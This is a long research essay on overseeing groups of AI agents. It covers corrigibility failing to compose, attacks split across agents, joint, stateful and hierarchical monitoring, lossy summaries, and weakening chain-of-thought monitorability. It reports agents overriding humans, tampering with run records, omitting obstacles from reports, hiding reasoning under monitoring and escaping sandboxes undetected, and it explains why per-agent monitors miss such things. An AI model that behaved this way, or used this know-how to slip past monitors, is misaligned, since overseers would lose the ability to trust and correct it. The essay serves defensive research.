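They build on a 2017 model with one agent. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. It is unsure of the action's value to the human, u, which may be negative. Its belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

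e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting gives the human a chance to stop a harmful action, but also a chance to reject a good one by mistake. The agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is confident enough to override the human.

Suppose two agents answer to one human. They choose at the same time and can't communicate, each knows what the other believes, and everyone receives the same payoff. If the value of doing both actions is the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together. A small departure from that sum can change this. Say each agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, and doing both adds a bonus of 0.15. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if it expects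 the other to act, its own action is worth 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so it acts without waiting. If both agents reason this way, they both override the human.

Agents can also override the human even when both agents would expect a better result from waiting. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by a different agent. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Each cell of the table lists the result agent 1 expects, then the result agent 2 expects.

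| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting to launching, with an expected payoff of 0.49 instead of 0.48. The same preference holds for agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its own. But if both wait, the human might run only the other agent's campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. Agent 1 therefore does slightly better by launching when agent 2 waits (0.41 instead of 0.39). If agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Launching together is the only cell in the table where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Both agents end up overriding the human, with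 expected payoffs of −0.10 and 0.10 instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they expected from waiting together.

Testing each agent alone covers only the cases in which the other campaign is off, and both agents pass. To find the problem, a supervisor would have to test them together or know what each believes about the other.

The result depends on the human making mistakes, because waiting would never be worse for either agent if the human always chose the best option. Communication might also help. In an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, so the systems could settle on the better one if each could trust the other to wait. The model also leaves out agents trained to accept a stop whatever they expect to gain from refusing. Developers who want agents to remain corrigible in groups have a reason to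 train them this way.

### How often does safety fail to compose?

Drawing on findings like these, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety is often non-compositional: a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, such as corrigibility, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has. Anderson cites a proof by Agrawal and colleagues and two incidents. In one, hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for Claude. In the other, the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used methods that other agents had shared, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

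The break-in is weaker evidence than the proof. Anderson notes that agents probably found the others' message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, working together made badly behaved agents more effective, and monitoring them one at a time could have caught some of them early.

Other studies have found groups behaving worse without anyone dividing up the work. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to answer either alone or after discussion in groups of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, all six found the harm more acceptable in a group. A supervisor could read the whole discussion in any member's record, but it would need the same model's solo answer to notice the shift. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues had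 models write strategies for situations in which selfish choices hurt everyone. When the agents put their own gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the population than older ones. Checking whether each strategy serves its own user wouldn't reveal this harm to the population.

Groups can also outperform their members. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of models discussed a question and agreed on an estimate. Across four subject areas, combining these group estimates gave more accurate answers than combining a much larger number of independent estimates. The advantage disappeared when every member was the same model. A supervisor that scored only each member's opening answer would underrate the mixed groups.

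Anthropic found a more even result when it set 45 agents to search for security flaws in open-source software and gave them a forum to share what they learned. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In code that both searched, they found a similar number of flaws per token. When one agent missed something in this task, it didn't spoil another's work, so checking each reported flaw separately loses little.

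These cases support Anderson's "often" if it means that testing agents individually isn't enough to show that a group of them is safe. They don't show that most groups are less safe than their members, and changing a group's structure can sometimes make it safer. Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review one another's work didn't reliably make teams as safe as single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams improved more reliably when the project manager wrote a safety document for the whole team and one coding agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, these two measures together made teams on all five models as safe as single agents. On the news task, teams came close for every model except Opus 4.6.

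The safety lead succeeded by checking the whole program as well as its parts. The sellers who matched prices to the penny produced no program to test, so a supervisor could discover what they had done only by comparing their records.

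## Does it help to read all the agents' records together?

In experiments, supervising models have caught more attacks when they read all the agents' records together than when they read each agent's records separately, with similar false alarm rates. This works best when the supervising model knows which records are related and those records show how the agents' actions fit together. Both conditions are hard to meet in a company that runs thousands of agents.

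### When only the union of the records shows the harm

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal account of a split harm. Suppose an orchestrator divides a harmful goal, h, into requests q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₖ, and sends each request to a different agent. The harm is split if

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Here ∪ means "taken together with", ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish", and ⊭ means "is not enough to accomplish". A monitor that reads only the third agent's record may find something suspicious in q₃, but it won't find h.

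The orchestrator's record contains every request it sent, so Pramod and colleagues call it the natural place to watch. It should also be much shorter than all the agents' records combined. But it shows only what the orchestrator asked for and what the agents reported back. In the payment example, the orchestrator asked for fewer failed payments, but the agents chose the two rules that caused the double charges. The sellers who matched one another's prices had no orchestrator.

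If one company runs all the agents, it can merge their records into a single long record, ordered by time. If it runs only some of them, it sees the others only through the messages they exchanged with its own agents. Reid and colleagues call this the "population-scale monitoring gap" and recommend requiring companies to share incident reports. These reports would help most after someone has noticed a failure, and less while each company still sees only a part that looks innocent.

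Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the real campaign that Anderson cites, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations. In *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues simulated an AI company and found that the more agents coordinated in an attack, the less likely monitoring each agent separately was to catch any of them.

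A better model may not solve this. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove that a monitor judging one fragment of an attack at a time is subject to the limit

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ε

where ε measures how different the attack's fragments look from harmless ones. More exactly, it is the largest gap between how often the two kinds show any feature that the monitor can see. If ε is 0.02, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless fragments can catch at most 7% of the harmful ones, no matter how capable it is.

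### Adding up weak evidence

Evidence too weak to justify an alarm in one record can be strong enough across many. Suppose a monitor compares two explanations of a project, "harmful" and "harmless", and raises an alarm when the evidence for "harmful" reaches 20 to 1. Each record is 1.2 times as likely if the project is harmful as if it is harmless. If the records are independent, their ratios multiply, so sixteen records give 1.2¹⁶, or about 18 to 1, and a seventeenth raises the total to about 22 to 1, which triggers the alarm.

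That figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the chance that the project is harmful. If only one project in a thousand is harmful, evidence of 22 to 1 raises the chance to about 2%. To reach odds of 20 to 1 that such a project is harmful, the monitor would need 55 records.

The multiplication also assumes that the records are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the project was harmful, seeing one record would not help us predict another. Suppose all 17 records look slightly odd because all 17 agents used the same new network tool. The monitor then has only one piece of evidence, recorded 17 times, and the ratio is still 1.2 to 1. If the 17 agents instead worked from four templates, and the templates caused the oddity, the ratio would be 1.2⁴, or about 2 to 1.

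The monitor must also identify which records belong together. If it mixes the 17 records with 17 unrelated ones that each favour "harmless" by 1.2 to 1, the two sets cancel out. Gathering whatever looks suspicious doesn't solve this, because it produces false alarms. Suppose the ratio of 1.2 comes from a clue that appears in 60% of records from harmful projects and 50% of records from harmless ones. Among a thousand harmless records, about 500 will contain the clue, and any 17 of those would set off the alarm. The monitor has to group records by something other than the clue, and then count those that lack the clue as evidence that the project is harmless.

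Even a perfectly chosen group may contain no separate pieces of evidence to combine. The rule about resending payments is not suspicious on its own, and neither is the rule about numbering them, so each gives a ratio of 1 to 1, and multiplying the ratios gives 1 to 1 again. The evidence is in how the two rules interact, so a monitor has to read them together to find it.

### Putting records side by side isn't enough

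Hu and Wang tested this difference with attacks whose fragments each looked harmless. They measured detection by the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A trained detector scored about 0.5 both on separate fragments and on the fragments joined into one longer text. A check of whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single working object scored 1.0. Their attacks mainly assembled into computer code, where "fitting together" has a clear meaning. Nobody has an equally clear test for a team's loan proposal or a set of prices.

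*Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reading directly, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and an alarm threshold set at a 2% false alarm rate. The monitor flagged 3% of successful split attacks when it read each agent's record separately, and 41% when it read the whole team's records together. When one agent carried out the same task alone, the monitor flagged 82%.

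Reading the records together recovered about half of the detection lost when attacks were split among agents. Part of the remaining gap comes from the threshold of 8.5 out of 10, which fell between the median suspicion scores for whole teams (7.9) and single agents (9.0). Joint reading raised the score for one attack from 1 to 9 because the agents' actions together showed the harm. But in some cases the records didn't contain the evidence the model needed. The score for another attack stayed at 1 because the failure that made the team's actions harmful didn't appear in any agent's record.

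Kitaoka and colleagues also asked the monitor to explain what the agents had done, which tests understanding more directly than a suspicion score does. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a complete explanation in 1.4% of readings when one necessary agent's record was missing, and in 31% when it had the full team's records. When a single agent did everything, the figure was 50%. Reading the records together therefore greatly improved the model's understanding, but it still failed to explain the whole scheme in most readings.

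These results are worst cases, because people had refined the attacks against the monitor, and the monitor saw neither the agents' reasoning nor their messages to one another. But the researchers made joint reading easier in one respect by telling the monitor which agents formed the team.

### A monitor that groups records as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, note that Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. They built a monitor that does this automatically while the agents are still working. It is "stateful" because it keeps evidence from earlier sessions, including those of other users, and it processes each new request in five steps:

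1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the agent's session so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group of sessions. The request joins the nearest group if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
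4. Each group keeps its suspicious excerpts, with duplicates removed, in order of their scores.
5. If the request scores high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the group has built up enough moderately suspicious excerpts, a language model reads the most suspicious excerpts together. It then allows or refuses the request.

The software decides whether a group has enough evidence by adding the group's highest scores and comparing the sum with a threshold. Adding scores resembles multiplying the ratios in the example of the 17 records, because multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Removing duplicates deals with the most obvious cases in which evidence is not independent. The language model in the last step also has instructions to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

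Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks built from hacking exercises. One model had split the attacks among agents in separate accounts. The researchers hid the attacks in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it. Both systems used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison measures the effect of grouping rather than a difference in model ability.

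| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Per-agent | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Per-agent | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the larger scale, it could reach 85% detection with a false alarm rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the per-agent monitor. The improvement is modest, and even a low false alarm rate can affect many people. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 harmless ones. Real traffic probably contains far fewer attacks than one conversation in a hundred, so the ratio of false alarms to true ones would be higher.

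About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor, because the software compared each one with a limited number of group centres instead of every earlier session. Only the few escalated requests had to wait for a model to read across sessions.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related sessions could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed review, and that ambiguous excerpts could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design so that the monitor considers several nearby groups at once. They also found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while more history within a single conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens. They say the method helps but doesn't solve the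 problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

### Grouping by user, and finding ordinary faults

Another way to choose the group is to collect everything done under one account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts from an expert-written list of the components that each kind of attack requires. For every session, a model marks which components the AI system produced. The marks accumulate for each user, and an alarm goes off when a user has obtained a set share of the components for any one attack. Harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence, because they never remove a mark.

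Judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet, which pools sessions, caught 75.0%, and the published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct, so pooling caught many more attacks with little loss of accuracy. However, Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and it assumes that each attacker uses one account. It may also wrongly flag people with long histories, since a computer security teacher's honest work over a year could include every component of an attack.

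Real attackers use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three rival AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One typical prompt asked for careful data analysis and looked harmless by itself. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts partly through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and network addresses, which a monitor would not find by reading conversations. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms could corroborate the link.

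Reading the records together also finds faults that involve no bad intent. *Taxi* (2026) describes software that groups similar steps from many agents' runs. One group contained searches that had returned nothing. A broken tool was reporting "no matches" for searches that should have succeeded, and each agent had reasonably believed it. A single record would show only an unsuccessful search, but a large group of identical failures pointed to the tool. Another group showed that an expired login had caused failures across many runs, so staff could treat them as one incident.

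### What joint reading costs

When a monitor reads all the agents' records together, the computation it needs can grow faster than the number of agents. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole record at every step, its work grows roughly with the square of the record's length. Suppose 20 agents each write 100 messages. If the monitor responds to each new message by rereading only the record of the agent that wrote it, it reads about 101,000 messages in all. If it rereads all 20 records each time, it reads about 2 million.

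Accuracy can suffer too, even when all the records fit easily in the model's context window. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested a model that received every session in one prompt. When the attack was visible only across sessions, the model caught about half as many attacks as in an easier test. A version that read only the 50 most informative fragments kept its detection rate in the harder test. Selecting fragments is also risky, because one that looks harmless may matter only once another appears. In Isak and Dressman's test, a selection of 20 messages per user caught 72.0% of attacks, slightly fewer than Magnet's running list.

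Joint reading also requires someone to keep the records, which many customers don't want. When Anthropic released its Mythos-class models in 2026, it required business customers to let it store their data for 30 days, which it said would let it look for patterns of misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after customers objected. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, which is designed to find patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

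Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's own staff. Customers will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control, an option Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. This protects confidential material, but if each customer holds its own data and reviews its own flags, an attack spread across several customers may look like a minor oddity to each.

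Automated grouping can reduce how much people need to read. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic while protecting privacy. In one of its examples, many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same subject, but no single conversation broke the rules. A small number of authorised staff reviewed the suspicious group and found that the accounts were working together.

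That review also guards against wrong groupings, which can harm innocent people. In the distillation case, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed its traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A supervisor that treated everything from the network as one project would have blamed those customers too.

The opposite mistake is to leave related records apart. Grouping by similarity makes this likely when agents do different kinds of work. Brown and colleagues' method depends on the parts of an attack resembling one another. One of the two payment agents wrote about slow networks and the other about reference numbers, so software that groups similar texts might never put their records together. The company could easily group them because it knows that both agents worked on the same project.

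## What is lost before the agents' work reaches the supervisor?

Even when a company knows which agents worked together, much of the information about their work can be lost before it reaches the supervising model. The records are too long to read in full, summaries omit details, agents withhold facts, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### More text than a model can read

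Suppose 1,000 agents work on one large software project and each writes 2 million tokens, for a total of 2 billion. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on reading long texts, reports that the context windows of leading commercial models have settled at about 1 million tokens. A window of that size would hold 0.05% of what the agents wrote, and one ten times as large would hold 0.5%.

Separate copies of a model could read the records, using two context windows per agent, but they would again be reading about one agent at a time. A supervising model could take in reports on all 1,000 agents at once only if each report were at most 1,000 tokens long, which is about 750 words to cover a record of 1.5 million words.

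Keeping the records is much easier than reading them, since 2 billion tokens of plain text take up about 8 gigabytes. A supervising model can check the original when it doubts a report, provided the store is complete and includes every message between agents. The agents must not be able to alter the store. OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, had tried to alter their own run records, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR found no evidence that any agent had managed to tamper with its reasoning.

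### Summaries of summaries

A fact from one of the payment agents might pass through three summaries. The agent condenses its earlier work to free space in its window, then reports to a team's orchestrator, which reports to the supervising model. If each summary keeps a decisive fact with probability 0.8, the fact arrives with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about half the time. The 0.8 is an illustration, not a measurement. The double charges depend on two facts, the rule about resending and the rule about numbering. If the summaries keep or drop them independently, both arrive with probability 0.512², or about 0.26. To get both through nine times in ten, each layer would have to keep each fact about 98% of the time.

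The real probability of losing a fact depends on which fact it is. A summariser keeps what looks important, and a five-second wait before resending looks unimportant unless the summariser has also read about the numbering. So facts that matter only in combination are probably among the most likely to be lost.

Agents also leave out things they know to be important. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to company safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A supervisor that relied on their reports would learn less about what had gone wrong.

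Sometimes the summariser fails on the passage a supervisor most needs. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes a test in which Claude Mythos tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A second model was summarising Mythos's reasoning, and at one point it apparently refused, writing that it couldn't help with this line of thinking. A company can treat such a refusal as a flag and send the original text to a reviewer. METR's investigators also had trouble with summaries when they studied the Hugging Face break-in.

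Even so, summaries of summaries can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. In 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Any one click looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that gives each interaction a score for harm can't tell them apart. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic dealt with this:

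1. A model condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. The summary has a set structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
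3. The model also assigns a harm level, which determines whether a person reviews the case.

The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list.

Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, counting summaries with minor gaps as passes. The reports on overall patterns were harder to grade. If reviewers agreed that a report pointed to a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure is better at catching false accusations than missed harms, because reviewers have no reason to open the originals when a report looks clean.

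A company could fix that by also sampling raw records whose summaries look harmless. Suppose the summaries of 10 of the 1,000 agents omit a serious fault. Reading 30 full records at random gives only about a 26% chance of finding any of those ten. The same sample is much better for measuring how often the summariser omits important facts. If the summariser drops a fifth of them, a check of 30 such facts will find six missing on average, and almost always at least one.

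Hierarchical summarisation suits click farms because every short summary can keep the same telling fact, the click, and its repetition across summaries reveals the pattern. The payment fault comes from two different details that appear only once each. A fixed format for the agents' reports might preserve them. If every agent had to state what its code does when a reply is late and how it recognises a repeated request, both details would be kept even if a summariser would have left them out, and ordinary software could list all 20 agents' entries side by side. However, somebody has to think of the right fields beforehand. Anthropic added summaries to its classifiers partly because nobody could list every harm in advance.

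### Finding facts is easier than combining them

A fact that reaches the supervising model's context window may still have no effect on its conclusions. Models are very good at finding one sentence in a long text but much worse at combining information scattered through it. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a set of long-text tests in two languages, models averaged above 80 out of 100 at finding information and at putting passages in order. They averaged 57.7 at integrating information from across the text and below 49 at tracking whether it was consistent.

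*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can combine information from many items that are each easy to classify. Short items, such as sentences with a positive or negative tone, were joined into one long text, each with a user and a date. Models then had to answer questions about the whole collection, such as which label was most common or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. Most models scored below 50% on texts of 128,000 tokens. They could label the items but failed at finding the relevant ones and combining the results.

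More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Raising the reasoning setting on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing. It gave no answer in 56% of the attempts the researchers examined, apparently because it tried to label every item and ran out of room.

Bertsch and colleagues also tested models on transcripts of hours-long Dungeons & Dragons sessions, asking about dice rolls and spells. These resemble agents' records more closely than the artificial texts do, since players return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. The transcripts were about as hard for models as artificial texts of the same length.

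Input length itself seems to cause part of the trouble. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on problems that included all the evidence they needed, with irrelevant text inserted between the evidence and the question. Accuracy dropped substantially, even when the models could reproduce the evidence word for word.

Long texts can also make a model wrongly believe that it has finished. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose context keeps growing, one agent searched a shop's catalogue for suitable products. It received 100 items, none of which qualified, and concluded that it had seen the whole catalogue. A supervising model that made the same mistake would clear a project after reading only part of it. The company can guard against this with simple software that tracks which records the model has opened. Other agents in the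 test found the correct values but later copied them wrongly.

These scores are for models released up to early 2026, and later models may do better. But near-perfect results at finding single facts are poor evidence that a model can supervise a group of agents.

### Models that call themselves

A model can also treat a long text as a file to explore, without loading all of it into its context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the text in a programming environment and at first gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. It saves the answers and can run more code on them. By putting the calls in a loop, a few lines of code can launch thousands of them or compare every piece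 with every other. The called models only answer at a recursion depth of 1, but at greater depths they can also write code and make their own calls.

The table gives scores out of 100 for four arrangements built on GPT-5. The summarising agent condenses what it has read whenever its context window fills up.

| | Questions across 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Oolong (131,000 tokens) | Pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
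|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 alone** | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| **Summarising agent** | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| **Recursive, depth 1** | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| **Recursive, depth 3** | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in its context window. The summarising agent scored about 20 points lower than the recursive system on the same documents, but it used a much weaker model to write its summaries, which may explain part of the difference.

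The test on pairs is the closest to the payment problem. Each question required a model to compare nearly all the pairs of entries in the text. GPT-5 got almost nothing right, even though the text filled barely an eighth of its context window and nothing had to be left out. When it wrote code to make the comparisons, its score rose to 58, and to 76 with deeper recursion, at two to two and a half times the cost per question.

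However, the questions told the model what kind of pair to look for. Nobody tells a supervising model to compare the rule for late replies with the rule for numbering requests, so it would have to check every pair of records for any way they might interact badly. A thousand records make 499,500 pairs, and reading each pair in full would take about 2 trillion tokens. Reading 300-token summaries instead would take about 300 million tokens, which is less than reading every full record once, but the summaries would have to include both rules. To find faults that involve three agents, the model would have to check about 166 million combinations.

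Deeper recursion can also waste computation and lower scores. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, which made redundant calls, took far longer and used a very large number of tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5's score on questions about computer code fell from 66 at depth 2 to 58 at depth 3.

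### Facts that stay with one agent

Some facts never enter a report because the agent that knows them doesn't tell the others. Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents measured this with a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists also use with people. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option. Each agent also knows facts that the others don't, and these should lead the group to choose the better option.

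Across 400 rounds per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so in 17–36% of rounds, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the choice was easy with full information. According to Anthropic, human groups fail in the same way when people never mention the facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

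A supervising model that read only the discussion would see agents agreeing for sensible reasons. A complete message log wouldn't help if an agent never mentioned a fact it knew, though the fact would still be in that agent's record, for instance in a file it had opened. The single agent's success suggests a remedy in which each agent writes down what it knows before discussion starts, and a supervising model decides from the combined lists. That should work well when the lists are short, but with thousands of entries the supervising model would run into the problems that *Oolong* measured.

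Pooling everyone's facts also brings in the false ones. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scouts each reported to it on part of that world. One scout told lies that affected the decisions, and nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

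The agent was in much the same position as a supervising model that sees only reports. It could catch the liar only because other scouts had looked at the same things. A company can create this overlap by having two agents report independently on anything important, and it can also tell the supervising model that reports may be wrong. The overlap requires extra work, and it gives less protection if both agents make the same mistake.

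A supervising model that always sides with the majority will usually be safe from the one lying scout in the first experiment, but in the second it will ignore the one agent that knows a decisive fact. Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical or more trusting in general would fix one failure and worsen the other. A better approach is to cite the part of the raw record that supports each claim, as Anthropic's usage reports do. The supervising model can then check the evidence behind an unusual claim instead of guessing from how many agents agree with it.

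### Reasoning that models don't write down

A supervising model may receive an agent's complete record and still not learn why the agent acted as it did. The agent's visible reasoning has been one of the best sources of this information. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

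The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. By December, several of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI had expected a decline. In May, its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had drawn on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might erode. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties weakened faster than AISI anticipated.

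AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this can also make an ordinary engineering decision without writing down its reasoning. If the payment agent picks a five-second wait this way, the record will show the number but not the pressure to reduce failed payments that led to it.

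Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI asked models to change their reasoning text in specified ways, and GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Astra sometimes wrote much less when it learned that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some of its successful simulated attacks, the record contained only tool calls and no reasoning. AISI found that models still struggle to maintain this control when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

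A monitor that sees only actions misses more. AISI told models to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

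*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in OpenAI's own models. The better a model learns to predict text in its initial training, the more it can work out without writing. Some changes to a model's design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its visible reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

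Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so they can compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. This seems to make them more capable, but it also makes their written reasoning sparser.

An agent that can alter or omit its reasoning doesn't necessarily intend to deceive. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. Visible reasoning can also mislead, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident, when the monitor flagged far fewer actions after reading the agent's justification. But missing reasoning is a greater loss when a model supervises a group than when it supervises one agent, because agents often mention in their reasoning that they are relying on someone else's work.

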